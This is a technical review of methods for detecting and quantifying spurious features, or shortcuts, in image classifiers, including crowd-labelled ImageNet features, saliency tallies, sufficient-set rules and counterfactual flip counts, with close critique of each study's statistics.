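Describing saliency maps image by image is slow. Balayn and colleagues' crowd workers needed 28 minutes for ten images, and at that rate 100 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take one person about 4,700 hours. It is faster to have people judge an internal feature of the network instead of each image. They decide what the feature responds to by looking at the few images that activate it most strongly, and a program applies their answer to many more images in which the same feature is active. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) covered all 1,000 classes with about 13 hours of labelling in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. This approach is only useful if what people see in the top few images also holds for images that activate the feature less strongly.

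### Five images for each feature

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) took their features from ResNet-50, a common network design. Its last layer before the class scores produces 2,048 numbers for each image, and each number is a feature. They used a version trained on images with small changes designed to fool the network, a method called adversarial training. Earlier research had found that the features of networks trained this way often correspond to things people can recognise.

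Nobody can inspect 2,048 features for every class, so Singla and Feizi ranked them by their average contribution to the class score:

$$IV_{i,j} = \bar r_j(i)\, w_{i,j}$$

Here $\bar r_j(i)$ is the average value of feature $j$ over the training images that the network classifies as class $i$, and $w_{i,j}$ is the weight that multiplies the feature in the score for that class. The top five features for each of 232 classes gave 1,160 pairs of a class and a feature. Most of these classes were ones on which networks do unusually well or badly.

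Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged each pair of class and feature. One panel showed the five images that activated the feature most, chosen from those the classifier assigned to the class. It also showed heatmaps of where the feature was active and copies of the images that an algorithm had altered to amplify the feature. The other panel described the class with its name, a definition, Wikipedia links and three photographs. The workers decided whether the highlighted thing was part of the main object, a separate object or the background, and gave a reason. If most chose a separate object or the background, the feature counted as "spurious", the usual word in this literature for a shortcut. Otherwise it counted as "core".

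The workers judged 160 features spurious, and 93 classes had at least one. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five features were spurious. The 160 make up 14% of the features, but this figure does not measure the share of images in which a shortcut decides the classifier's answer. The count probably understates the number of shortcuts, because the study stopped at five features per class and spurious features were more common at ranks four and five than at ranks one to three.

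### From five images to 65

To extend the labels, Singla and Feizi ranked the roughly 1,300 training images of each class by the feature's value and applied the workers' answer to the top 65, or 5%. They used the map of where the feature was active as a rough outline of the concept. The resulting collection has 52,521 images.

The top five images may show the concept more clearly than the rest. A feature that seems to respond to water in five pictures of open lakes could turn out, in the sixtieth image, to respond to any smooth grey surface. Singla and Feizi therefore showed workers the five highest-ranked and five lowest-ranked of the 65 images, with heatmaps, and asked whether both groups highlighted the same thing. For 152 of the 160 spurious features (95%), most workers said yes. This is a fair test of the 65 images, because the lowest-ranked are the most likely not to show the concept,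 but it leaves out the other 95% of the class.

In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) labelled five features for all 1,000 classes. They checked the labels further down the ranking, on images in the top 20% of the class, and 95.3% of the 5,000 pairs passed. They also looked at the images that activate a feature least. This helps with a weakness that Singla and Feizi acknowledge, which is that a heatmap cannot point to a property such as gender or race. In a task that classifies celebrities' hair as blond or brown, the faces at the top of one feature's ranking all appeared to be of one race, and the faces at the bottom all appeared to be of another. An annotator who saw only the top images and their heatmaps might have labelled the feature "face".

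However, the ranking doesn't give a presence rate. It orders images from most water to least, with no cutoff between those that contain water and those that don't. Neuhaus and colleagues did report a presence rate for feeders in ImageNet's hummingbird pictures, but they had to check the images to get it. A feeder is visible in 15% of the training images and part of one in another 15%, so the rate is 15% or 30% depending on whether a part counts.

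### When features and concepts don't match one to one

A network with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes has to use many features for more than one class. Wang and colleagues show one feature that responds to flowers, which makes it core for "daisy" and spurious for "monarch butterfly". Labelling each pair of class and feature separately handles this case. It also limits the errors caused by a feature that responds to unrelated things in different classes, since the feature only needs to respond to one thing within each class. A feature that responds to two things within a class could still pass the comparison of high and low images if both things appear in both groups.

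Several features can also respond to the same thing. Neuhaus and colleagues found that three of the top five features for "badger" in the network behind Salient ImageNet had the same five top images. Such duplicates can push rarer concepts out of the top five. The hummingbird feeder, for example, is not among the top five features for its class. Of the 100 classes that Neuhaus and colleagues later used for testing, 46 have no spurious feature in the larger version of Salient ImageNet.

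Their own method looks for combinations of features that vary within a class. For class $k$, it multiplies each feature by its weight to get a list of contributions $\psi_k(x)$, which add up to the class score apart from a constant. Principal component analysis then finds the directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ in which these contributions vary most across the class's training images, with every direction at right angles to the others. Each direction $v_l$ adds an amount $\alpha_l(x)$ to the score of image $x$:

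$$\alpha_l(x) = s_l\, d_l(x), \qquad d_l(x) = \sum_j v_{l,j}\,\big(\psi_{k,j}(x) - m_{k,j}\big), \qquad s_l = \sum_j v_{l,j}$$

Here $j$ indexes the features, and $m_{k,j}$ is the average contribution of feature $j$ in the class. The distance $d_l(x)$ is how far the image lies from that average along the direction, and $s_l$ converts this distance into points of class score. The $\alpha$ values sum to the difference between the image's score and the score at the class average. A feeder component of 3 therefore raises the image's "hummingbird" score by 3.

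For each of the 128 components with the most variation, the researchers started from a plain grey image and changed the pixels to make $\alpha$ as large as possible within a limit. They kept the ten components whose generated images the network most confidently assigned to the class. Generated images help because the feeder and the hummingbird usually appear together in photographs, which makes their effects hard to separate. If the grey image turns into something like a feeder with no bird, and the network confidently classifies it as a hummingbird, the feeder is probably enough on its own to produce that classification. A machine-learning researcher marked a component as spurious only if the generated image mostly showed something other than the class object, the five top photographs consistently showed the same thing, and the heatmaps fell mainly outside the object. A second person reviewed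 the 337 marked components, and 322 remained.

| | Classes | Features or components per class | Who decided | Spurious | Classes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and Feizi | 232 | 5 | majority of five crowd workers | 160 | 93 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 | 5 | majority of five crowd workers | 630 | 357 |
| Neuhaus and colleagues | 1,000 | 10 | two people who had to agree | 322 | 233 |

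Neuhaus and colleagues examined twice as many candidates per class as Wang and colleagues but kept about half as many. They attribute the lower number to their stricter criteria, since they wanted only shortcuts that trigger the class when the object is absent.

### Part of the object or not

"Spurious" is a judgement about what the label means, so it can change with the wording of the question even when the network and images stay the same. In an early trial, Singla and Feizi defined a spurious attribute as one that could be removed without changing the label. Workers marked a dog's limbs as spurious, because a dog without visible limbs is still recognisably a dog. The final version asked whether the attribute was part of the object, so limbs counted as core.

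Workers' votes can also give nearly identical features different labels. For the class "groom", Neuhaus and colleagues found four features in the Salient ImageNet data with very similar images and heatmaps. The workers had labelled three of them spurious and one core, and three of the four votes were 3 to 2. Requiring two people to agree, as Neuhaus and colleagues did, removes some borderline cases, but it also removes real shortcuts that one of the two is unsure about.

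### The effect on accuracy and false predictions

A label such as "spurious" describes what a feature responds to. We need a separate test to find out whether, and how much, a classifier relies on that concept, and the three groups tested this in different ways.

Singla and Feizi added noise to the highlighted region and measured the loss of accuracy in a standard ResNet-50. Without noise, it classified 95.4% of the "drake" images correctly. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any of the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region. Across all classes, however, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise in core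 regions as in spurious ones. Singla and Feizi conclude that the networks don't distinguish between the two, but the result could also mean that this kind of noise harms these networks wherever it falls. The drop in accuracy is similar to a flip rate, but noise degrades the water without removing it, and the rough outline of the region may include some of the duck.

Wang and colleagues avoided altering images. They gave each image a "spuriosity" score, the average of its spurious features after adjusting for the class:

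$$\text{spuriosity}(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S(c)|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal S(c)}\frac{r_i(x)-\mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

where $\mathcal S(c)$ is the set of spurious features for class $c$, $r_i(x)$ is the value of feature $i$ for the image, and $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are its mean and standard deviation over the class. They then compared accuracy on the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring test images of each class. All 89 networks they tried did worse on the low-scoring images, by roughly 10 to 30 points. The differences between classes followed a similar pattern in most networks (an average correlation of 0.69), which suggests that the shortcuts come largely from the shared training data.

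But the two groups contain different photographs, and an otter out of the water may be harder to recognise for other reasons. The gap was negative in 15.7% of the classes. For "car wheel", average accuracy was 54.2 points lower on images that showed a lot of the car, presumably because the networks answered with a type of car. Wang and colleagues found that 63.8% of their spurious features are core for some other class. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the high-scoring images contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% of the low-scoring ones. Part of the gap therefore comes from images for which more than one label would be right.

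The two kinds of test can also rank models differently. Wang and colleagues tested CLIP without further training on ImageNet, and it did better on the low-scoring images than its accuracy on the high-scoring ones would predict. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the outlines to all 1,000 classes and reports that CLIP transformers, also without that training, are highly susceptible to spurious features. The introduction to *Spuriosity Rankings* also lists CLIP as the most biased type of model, but this conflicts with the paper's results section.

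Neuhaus and colleagues tested classifiers on photographs that contain the shortcut but not the object, such as feeders without hummingbirds. For each of 100 of their spurious components, they selected 75 such photographs from a collection of nine million. They then measured how well a classifier's probability for the class separates these photographs from real pictures of the class. The measure, AUC, is the chance that a random picture of the class gets a higher probability than a random picture of the shortcut alone, so a classifier that ignores the shortcut should score 1. The average was 0.630 for the network they had used to find the shortcuts and 0.803 for ConvNeXt-L, a more accurate network trained on the same 1,000 classes. ConvNeXt-L's average rose to 0.910 when it was first trained on a larger version of ImageNet.

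A network can have a high AUC and still make many false predictions. That last network scored 0.93 for "quill", where the shortcut is handwriting, but it classified 71% of the handwriting images as quills (76% according to a caption in the same paper). These percentages don't apply to handwriting images in general, because an image only entered the set if at least two of four classifiers had already misclassified it. The researchers also ran a small check without this filter, collecting ten images each of feeders, canal-side buildings and US flags. Their network classified 6 of the feeders as hummingbirds, 8 of the building images as gondolas and 7 of the flags as flagpoles. Six errors in ten images are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, but the shortcuts clearly work on images that no classifier had selected.

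They also removed the spurious components' positive contribution to the class score, without retraining the network. On the same 30 images, the false predictions fell to 3, 4 and 0, while accuracy on the ordinary test set dropped only from 57.4% to 56.8%. Since the images stayed the same, this is good evidence that the labelled components caused many of the errors. It doesn't show how often the network depends on a feeder when the picture contains a hummingbird, which we would need to know to make a claim about the whole class.

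### Names from programs, and how often they are wrong

Programs can also name the features, but the names still need to be checked. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction over Background Knowledge* (Dalal, 2024) compared three ways of naming the 64 neurons in one layer of a network that recognises scenes. The first used logical reasoning over about two million Wikipedia categories to find a description that fits the images that strongly activate a neuron but not the other images. The second, CLIP-Dissect, chose from 20,000 common English words by matching them with the images. The third used GPT-4 to identify how the two groups of images differed, based on lists of the objects in each.

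Dalal then searched Google Images for each name. A name counted as confirmed if at least 80% of the resulting images activated the neuron, regardless of how many images for other names also did. "Building" was confirmed with 89.0%, although 72.3% of the images for other names activated its neuron too. "Cross walk" was also confirmed, but it is a much better name for its neuron, which was activated by 88.7% of the "cross walk" images and only 28.9% of the images for other names.

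*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) addresses this weakness by measuring how many images without the named concept activate the neuron. For "buffet", 12.4% of images without a buffet activated the neuron to at least 20% of its maximum. The paper presents this figure as the chance that a detection is wrong, but that chance also depends on how common buffets are. Suppose 20 of 1,000 images show a buffet and the neuron detects all of them. It would also respond to about 122 of the other 980, so 86% of its detections would be wrong. Estimating how often a concept appears by counting activations therefore requires correcting for these false detections.

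The paper repeats the measurement on photographs from ADE20K, a collection of scenes with labelled objects, after crowd workers had added missing labels to 1,050 of them. The rate fell from 45.1% to 5.9% for "building and dome", but rose from 12.4% to 25.8% for "buffet" and from 6.8% to 16.4% for "cross walk". At this threshold, 15 of 33 comparisons gave a significantly lower rate on the new images. The paper's final test pools only those 15 comparisons, so its favourable result is little evidence about the other names. Requiring several neurons to be active together worked better. One "skyscraper" neuron responded to 99.4% of skyscraper images and 54.9% of the rest, while a group of four responded together to 80.6% of skyscraper images and 13.1% of the rest.

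More recent work often replaces single neurons with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) tests such features by using them to classify unfamiliar kinds of images and to steer an image generator. Success shows that the features carry useful information, but these tests don't measure what share of a class's images a feature's name fits. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, warn that a feature's top images can mislead in transformers, networks that mix information from distant parts of an image, because the feature may be active in one place in response to pixels in another. They propose tracing each activation back to the pixels that caused it before naming the feature.

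*SpurLens* (2025) reverses the order by naming possible shortcuts first. GPT-4 proposed 32 for each of the 100 classes that Neuhaus and colleagues had tested, and the paper reports the one with the largest accuracy gap for each of five models that handle both images and text. For the tench, this was a net, a dock, reeds or a fishing rod, depending on the model, with gaps from 5.3 to 22 points. The smaller gaps could be due to chance because they come from groups of 50 images. If a model were right 90% of the time with or without the shortcut, two such groups would typically differ by around 6 points by chance, and choosing the largest of 32 gaps makes a high value even more likely.

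## Tallies from segmentation models and object detectors

Segmentation models and object detectors can label every image of a class automatically, so people don't have to describe heatmaps one at a time or judge a feature by its top five images. However, someone usually has to choose the possible labels in advance.

### Ink in photographs of skin

The simplest tally covers a single concept. *Global Saliency* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2019) tallies ink marks in a set of 12,563 photographs of skin lesions. The marks show where to take a biopsy and appear in about two thirds of the photographs, so a network that diagnoses the lesions might use them. The researchers trained a segmentation network to outline the ink, computed the mean saliency of the inked pixels in each photograph, and averaged the results for each of seven diagnoses.

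Averaging across photographs assumes that a given saliency score means the same thing in each of them. With some methods, the pixel scores add up to the network's confidence in its answer. If the confidence is 0.9 and the scores of the inked pixels add up to 0.3, the ink accounts for a third of the confidence. With other methods, the scores have no fixed total. Pfau and colleagues use an alternative that works on any scale. They take the most salient 2% of pixels in each photograph and calculate what share of them is ink.

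To check whether these numbers reflect what a network has learned, they trained the same design on three versions of the data. In the baseline version, the share of images with ink ranged from 48% to 76% depending on the diagnosis. In the second version it was 66% for every diagnosis, and in the third it was 100%, so ink gave no information about the disease in either. Ink saliency should therefore differ less between diagnoses for networks trained on those two versions. Its variance fell from 0.007 for the baseline network to 0.003 for the 66% version, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.33).

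They also tested whether ink saliency predicts errors. They measured accuracy on the photographs where ink was least salient, then gradually added the others. As they did, accuracy rose for melanoma and seborrheic keratosis (a harmless growth) and fell for the other diagnoses combined, as expected if the network treated ink as a sign of those two conditions. But in the original data, ink was less common with both of them (58%) than overall (66%), so the network can't simply have learned that inked lesions tend to be melanomas. Pfau and colleagues suggest that the ink resembles skin pigment, but say this needs confirming.

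The best measure also differs between the two tests. The 2% measure, computed on a gradient-based map, predicted the baseline network's errors better than the alternatives, but it did not separate that network from the other two. The researchers got more direct evidence by replacing everything except the ink with the photograph's average colour. The baseline network then kept its diagnosis for 52% of the images, while the network trained on the 66% version switched to "Other" for 79%. Some of the 52% could be coincidental if the baseline network gives most blanked-out pictures the same common diagnosis, but the contrast suggests that it is more likely than the other network to diagnose from ink alone.

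### One table for all the segments

Hinns and Martens point out that a global saliency of 15 means little on its own. An analyst has to compare it with the value for another network, or for another part of the picture such as the lesion. Their Segment Attribution Tables (SATs) allow the second comparison by listing the mean saliency of every named segment in an image, along with its size, rough position and total saliency. The method works with any heatmap and produces values for every image with a named segment. Their Counterfactual Frequency tables count only edits that change the class, so an image adds nothing to them when no edit does so.

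Some saliency methods give negative scores to pixels that count against the class. SATs average the scores within a segment and then take the absolute value, so opposite signs cancel. A segment with half its pixels at +0.02 and half at −0.02 gets 0, while a segment with every pixel at +0.01 gets 0.01. Hinns and Martens chose this order so that segments with a consistent effect rank above noisy ones. But it can hide strong effects within a coarse segment. If a dog's eyes count strongly for "Chihuahua" and its ears strongly against, a single "head" segment may score close to zero. Taking the absolute value also removes the sign, so a watermark that lowers the "horse" score looks the same as one that raises it. And because the absolute value is taken for each image separately, a concept that raises the class score in half the images and lowers it in the other half still gets a high average.

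The next choice is between relative and absolute aggregation, the two averages in the earlier table of four horses. Suppose that one of ten horse pictures has a watermark, with a mean saliency of 0.010, and all ten have a mane, with a mean of 0.005. The watermark scores higher than the mane under relative aggregation (0.010 against 0.005) but lower under absolute aggregation (0.001 against 0.005). To score higher under absolute aggregation, it would have to appear in more than half of the pictures. One of Hinns and Martens's tables gives relative values of 0.0135 for the watermark and 0.0051 for the mane. With those values and a mane in every picture, the watermark would need to appear in more than about 38% of the pictures to score higher under absolute aggregation.

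SATs can also average ranks, which avoids putting different saliency maps on the same scale. The most salient segment in a picture has rank 1, and under absolute aggregation a missing segment gets a rank one below the last. If each of the nine pictures without a watermark has five segments, the watermark gets rank 6 in all nine and rank 1 in the tenth, for an average of 5.5. The penalty for a missing segment depends on how many segments the segmentation model found, so it would get rank 4 in a picture with three segments and rank 12 in a picture with eleven.

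Relative aggregation avoids this penalty, but if a segment appears in only one image, a single odd heatmap or wrong label can put it at the top. Hinns and Martens show both average ranks in their diagrams for individual classes, along with the number of images that contain the segment.

### Chihuahuas, climbers and watermarked zebras

The first experiments used VGG16, a standard network trained on ImageNet, and three of its classes: Chihuahua, fire truck and zebra. Hinns and Martens picked 100 images of each by hand, leaving out any that had the wrong label, were ambiguous, or showed something else more prominently. They asked ChatGPT for twelve regions likely to indicate each class, and removed any that were too abstract or hard to detect. DINO-X, a segmentation model that accepts any words as prompts, then outlined the remaining regions in the images.

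For the Chihuahua, the segments with the best average ranks were all parts of the face, with the eyes first. The difference between the ears and the head was not statistically significant. The paper gives the same kind of diagram for fire trucks and zebras but interprets only the Chihuahua result, which it calls logical for a dog that usually faces the camera. The Chihuahua result is weak evidence that the network has no shortcut for the breed, because a list of regions indicative of the class is unlikely to include a sofa or a lead. The selection also removed pictures in which other objects stood out, which weakens the evidence further.

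Six saliency methods largely agreed on the Chihuahua ranking. Hinns and Martens warn that this agreement can be misleading because the diagrams rank missing segments last. All six methods used the same segmentation, so a segment that DINO-X rarely found would rank low with every method.

The action-recognition experiment compares two small networks with the same design. In the training images, people climb on rock walls, dive underwater and fish at the water's surface, while the test images show the same actions in other settings. The first network was trained only on the training images. The second was also trained on some of the test images, and its training included random cropping and flipping. For climbing, diving and fishing, the person had a higher value in the second network's tables than in the first's, and rock, water and sea generally had lower values. The person still ranked first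 in only one of the six tables.

The change is in the direction expected if the tables track reliance on the background. But the comparison uses mean saliency, whose scale can differ between networks. In the skin study, Pfau and colleagues found significantly different saliency distributions for two networks whose confidence distributions they could not tell apart, and concluded that each network's values need separate normalisation. The order of person and rock within one network is therefore more reliable evidence than a rise or fall between networks. The second network also differed in both its settings and its use of cropping and flipping, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

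In their most informative experiment, Hinns and Martens trained a series of networks to tell horses from zebras, adding watermarks to a different proportion of the zebra images for each one. The watermarks varied in wording and appeared in a random corner. The tables came from a "fully watermarked" test set. This must mean every zebra had a watermark and no horse did, because a network that relied on the watermark alone classified the whole set correctly.

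The tables showed a clear signal once at least 15% of the zebra training images had a watermark. The difference in accuracy between the watermarked test set and a clean copy stayed small until the proportion passed 25%. At 25%, the watermark had an average rank of about 2.3 among the twelve segments, but the difference was only 3.6 percentage points. As the proportion rose further, the rank improved only to about 1.5, while the difference grew to 50 points because the last network classified every zebra without a watermark as a horse.

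A high rank alongside a small change in accuracy could mean that the saliency map overstates the watermark's importance. It could also mean that accuracy misses some of the network's reliance on the watermark, since adding one to a zebra image that the network already classifies correctly by the eyes can't raise accuracy. Pasting watermarks onto the horse images and counting how many the network then classified as zebras would have helped distinguish these explanations.

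The series also shows less about discovery than the 15% figure might suggest. Hinns and Martens gave DINO-X the word "watermark" in place of "neck", the least influential of the twelve segments, and computed the tables on images in which every zebra had a watermark. They showed that SATs are sensitive to a suspected feature when the analyst can name it and has many examples of it. An auditor with ordinary photographs might not know to look for watermarks and might have only a few images that contain them.

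### Sets of objects that are enough, and rules built from them

A saliency tally scores each concept on its own, but a classifier may need two concepts together or accept either one alone. Rules can express these combinations. *POEM* (Dadvar, Golab and Srivastava, 2022) gives the example "if bed then bedroom", for images that contain a bed in a region the network responds to. More recent methods build rules from minimal sufficient explanations, which are small sets of objects that can keep the class score high by themselves.

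Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models*, blur everything in an image except a set of objects $S$ and rerun the classifier. The set is sufficient if

$$f_y(x_S) \ge 0.95\, f_y(x)$$

where $f_y(x)$ is the score of class $y$ for the full image and $f_y(x_S)$ its score for the blurred one. The set is minimal if no smaller set within it passes the same test.

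In an invented example, a picture of a living room has a class score of 10, so the threshold is 9.5. The fireplace alone scores 9.6 and is sufficient. The sofa alone scores 7 and the coffee table alone scores 5, but together they score 9.7. The fireplace and painting together also reach the threshold, but this set is not minimal because the fireplace is sufficient without the painting. If there are no other minimal sets, the complete explanation is "fireplace OR (sofa AND coffee table)".

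A beam search finds such sets. It starts from the fully blurred image and reveals one object at a time. It stores any set that reaches the threshold, keeps a fixed number of the best remaining sets, adds another object to each of those, and repeats. Vasu and colleagues prove that every set the search returns is sufficient and minimal. The search finds all such sets only if it keeps enough candidates at each step and the score never falls when more objects become visible.

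Neither condition is certain to hold. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that a single input with $n$ features can have on the order of $2^n/\sqrt{n}$ minimal sufficient sets. For twelve objects, the worst case is 924 sets. Real photographs are probably much simpler, but a search that keeps only a few candidates can still miss some sets. On the second condition, Vasu and colleagues write only that the score typically grows as more of the image becomes visible. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) shows that the general measure of sufficiency for a single input does not always grow this way. For example, a bed could lower the "living room" score when it comes into view beside a sofa.

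To describe a class, the program pools the sets from all the class's images and looks for a short list of sets that covers those images. Finding the shortest list is generally too slow, so the program repeatedly picks the set that covers the most remaining images. The result is an OR of several ANDs. A second version handles all classes together with an ordered list of rules. Each rule assigns a class, and the first rule that fits an image applies.

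The order in which the program picks rules affects their percentages. Suppose that in ten bedroom pictures "bed" is sufficient in six and "wall AND lamp" in five, three of which are also among the six. If "bed" is picked first and each picture counts only towards the first rule that covers it, "bed" gets 60% and "wall AND lamp" gets 20%, although the latter is sufficient in 50% of the pictures. The procedure can also drop a shortcut. If the watermark alone is sufficient in a fifth of the horse pictures, but the horse's head is sufficient in those pictures and many others, the program picks the head first and leaves out the watermark because it covers no additional pictures.

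Even when the watermark appears in the list, its coverage shows how often it would be enough to keep the score above the threshold, not how much the classifier relies on it. If the rule "watermark" has 20% coverage, the watermark would be enough in a fifth of the pictures, but removing it might not change any answers. In the invented living room, the score stays above the threshold when the fireplace is blurred because the sofa and the coffee table remain. Provided that the search found every minimal set and the score never falls as objects appear, blurring an object brings the score below the threshold only when the object belongs to all of those sets. The test also uses the score of only one class, so another class could score higher in the blurred image and win.

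The rules contain only objects that are present, so they could not describe a network that relies on the absence of something, as a network in the Visual-TCAV letter experiment did.

Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, apply the same idea to parts of an object, with a threshold of 90% of the score. Their program cuts each image into small patches and searches for sufficient sets of them. To name the patches, it finds a similar-looking image in which a person has already labelled the parts, matches the two images point by point and copies the labels. For birds and cars, the researchers labelled only 15% of the images in each class. In a check on 158 ImageNet classes, the copied labels were right for 84.28% of the patches on average, so at least one label in a three-part rule could easily be wrong.

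Rathore and Tadepalli built the rules from 70% of the images and measured coverage on the rest. They also tried rules about position, such as "head above body". In their illustration, "head AND body" covers 19% of the images and "head above body" covers 54%, even though the explanations of the individual images are the same, because the second rule can also come from larger sets such as head, body and tail. They removed every relation involving the background from the position rules because they did not find these relations informative, which lowered coverage. An analyst searching for shortcuts would want to see those relations. Rathore and Tadepalli also caution that the same explanation may hold for more than one class, so the rules can't replace the classifier.

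Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models*, write rules about the neurons in the network's last layer instead of choosing object names first. They then edit the image to work out which visual concept each neuron stands for. Naming the concepts at this stage raises the same problems as labelling internal features.

### Putting questions to the explanations

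A set of rules for a large image collection can contain thousands of entries. *GLARE* (Vasu and Mangannavar, 2026) stores the explanations in a database so that people can ask about them in ordinary language. For example, a user might ask what percentage of bedroom images contain both a bed and a wall. A language model translates the question into SQL, the standard database query language. A second language model turns the rows the database returns into a sentence, which the user sees with a few example images.

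The rows come from applying the sufficient-set method of Vasu and colleagues to a VGG19 network on the ADE20K scenes. To train the translator, Vasu and Mangannavar generated 50,000 pairs of questions and queries from 24 templates. On 500 new questions from the same templates, the translator's main version returned the right result 95.2% of the time, compared with 74.4% for a program that matches fixed text patterns.

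The 95.2% score measures whether the query retrieved the same rows as a correct query would have. It doesn't measure whether those rows describe the classifier correctly, so it would be the same if the search had missed half of the sufficient sets or the object labels were wrong.

The translator also did much worse on unfamiliar questions. In a separate test of 300, it returned the right result for 35.0% overall, 12% of the informally worded questions, and none of those with double negatives. Yet 99.3% of the queries ran without an error, because the model tends to fall back on the closest familiar query. Vasu and Mangannavar describe this as graceful degradation, but it means the user gets an answer to a different question, with no sign that anything went wrong. Even on the familiar template for combinations of objects, which are the main reason for using rules, accuracy was only 49%.

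The paper reports a Fidelity+ of 0.113 and a Fidelity− of 0.992 for the faithfulness of the rows, but defines neither. Fidelity+ usually means how much the output changes when one removes the parts that the explanation names, and Fidelity− how much it changes when one keeps only those parts. A good explanation should have a high Fidelity+ and a low Fidelity−, so both figures would be very poor by these definitions. But 0.992 is more likely the share of images that keep their predicted class when only the named objects remain, because the method only accepts sets that keep at least 95% of the class score and so could hardly produce a change that large. In that case, the figure mostly confirms that the search met its threshold.

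The other figure, 0.113, could then mean two things. If it is also a share of unchanged predictions, removing the named objects changed the answer in about 89% of the images, which would be strong evidence that the classifier relies on them. If it is the amount of change, removing them had an effect of only about 11%, and the remaining evidence was usually enough for the classification. This difference matters more than the accuracy of the queries for anyone making a class-level claim from this database.

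The wording of the answers can also mislead. When asked which objects appear with sculptures in living rooms, the system answered that walls do 80% of the time and sofas 60%. These percentages represent 12 and 9 out of only 15 images. Since the database holds explanations, the 80% should mean that 80% of the living-room explanations containing a sculpture also contained a wall, but a reader would think it describes the photographs.

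### Which words enter the vocabulary

Each of these methods has a limited vocabulary. GLARE's translator learned 150 object names and 35 kinds of scene, and the SATs for ImageNet had twelve names per class. Hinns and Martens acknowledge that wrong labels, undetected objects and segments of the wrong size make the tables less useful, and that choosing good prompts takes an expert.

*ConEx* automates the choice of concepts. The language model GPT-4o proposes visual attributes for each class, and the segmentation model GroundedSAM looks for them in the images. For the golden retriever, GPT-4o proposed floppy ears, a thick tail, a golden or cream coat, a black nose, a friendly expression, wavy fur and an athletic build. All of these describe the dog. The list did not include a tennis ball, a lawn or an owner's hand, so the later steps could not find a shortcut that involved one of them.

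Two thresholds then decide which proposals remain. A concept has to appear in at least 15% of the class's images. It also has to reach 20% in spatial coverage, which compares the concept's outline with the outline of the whole object:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{area inside both outlines}}{\text{area inside at least one of them}}$$

A watermark on 10% of the horse pictures fails the first test. It would pass at 20%, roughly the proportion in PASCAL VOC, but a watermark in the corner does not overlap with the horse, so its coverage is zero, as is that of the grass beside the horse. The paper's formula applies to all the concepts of a class together, while the text describes discarding individual concepts that fail. If each concept has to reach 20% coverage alone, many small parts such as eyes and beaks would fail too. Either way, the coverage test favours concepts that lie on the object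 over background shortcuts.

The researchers tried looser and stricter thresholds on ImageNet. They judged the resulting saliency maps by how the classifier's output changed as they revealed (insertion) or removed (deletion) the most important pixels first.

| Minimum frequency | Minimum coverage | Concepts kept | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 5,835 | 56.81 | 11.82 |
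| 15% | 20% | 4,602 | 59.11 | 8.49 |
| 40% | 40% | 1,022 | 57.41 | 10.59 |

The scores in the middle row come from the main experiment, while the other two rows used five images per class. Elsewhere, the paper gives the number of concepts for the middle setting as 3,602. With either number, the vocabulary has about four or five concepts per class, and the strictest setting leaves roughly one.

*ConEx* attributes the lower scores at the loose setting to noisy concepts. Choosing thresholds by these scores is reasonable if the aim is a good map for the average image. But a shortcut in 5% of a class's images has little effect on an average, so the scores can't show whether the thresholds removed it.

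The class-level score has a similar bias. It adds up a concept's importance over all pixels and divides by the number of images in the class, including those without the concept. This is a form of absolute aggregation without the division by segment size that SATs use. A concept that is both rare and small would rank low even if it passed the thresholds.

In a study, 58 participants rated the resulting concept sets for ten ImageNet classes. The average ratings were 8.3 out of 10 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for how well the concepts matched the class. The last rating is a poor measure for an audit, because a list that included "watermark" under "horse" would probably have scored lower even if the classifier relied on watermarks.

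## Counting how often editing a concept changes the answer

A flip rate measures how often editing a concept changes the classifier's answer across many pictures. It doesn't depend on a saliency map, but the edit may alter more than the concept, and the answer may stay the same because other cues in the picture are enough to produce it.

### Counterfactual Frequency tables

Hinns and Martens build a Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) table this way. A segmentation model divides each image into named segments. A program then edits a single segment, by blurring it, changing its colour or repainting it with an image generator, and the classifier labels the edited image. If the label differs from the original one, the program records the segment's name. It repeats this for every segment, always starting from the unedited image. The entry for a name $l$ is

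$$\mathrm{CoF}(l) = \sum_{x=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m_x}\mathbf 1\big(\mathrm{label}(S_x^j)=l \;\wedge\; g(i_x,S_x^j)\neq c_x\big)$$

Here $i_x$ is one of $n$ images, $S_x^j$ is the $j$-th of its $m_x$ segments, $c_x$ is the class the classifier originally predicted, and $g(i_x,S_x^j)$ is the class it predicts after the edit. The indicator $\mathbf 1(\cdot)$ is 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

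The formula counts segments. If a picture has three separate trees and blurring any one of them changes the class, the picture adds 3 to the count for "tree". An edit that corrects a wrong answer also counts, because the formula compares the new answer with the classifier's own first answer. Converting the count to a percentage requires a denominator, and the published tables use several different ones.

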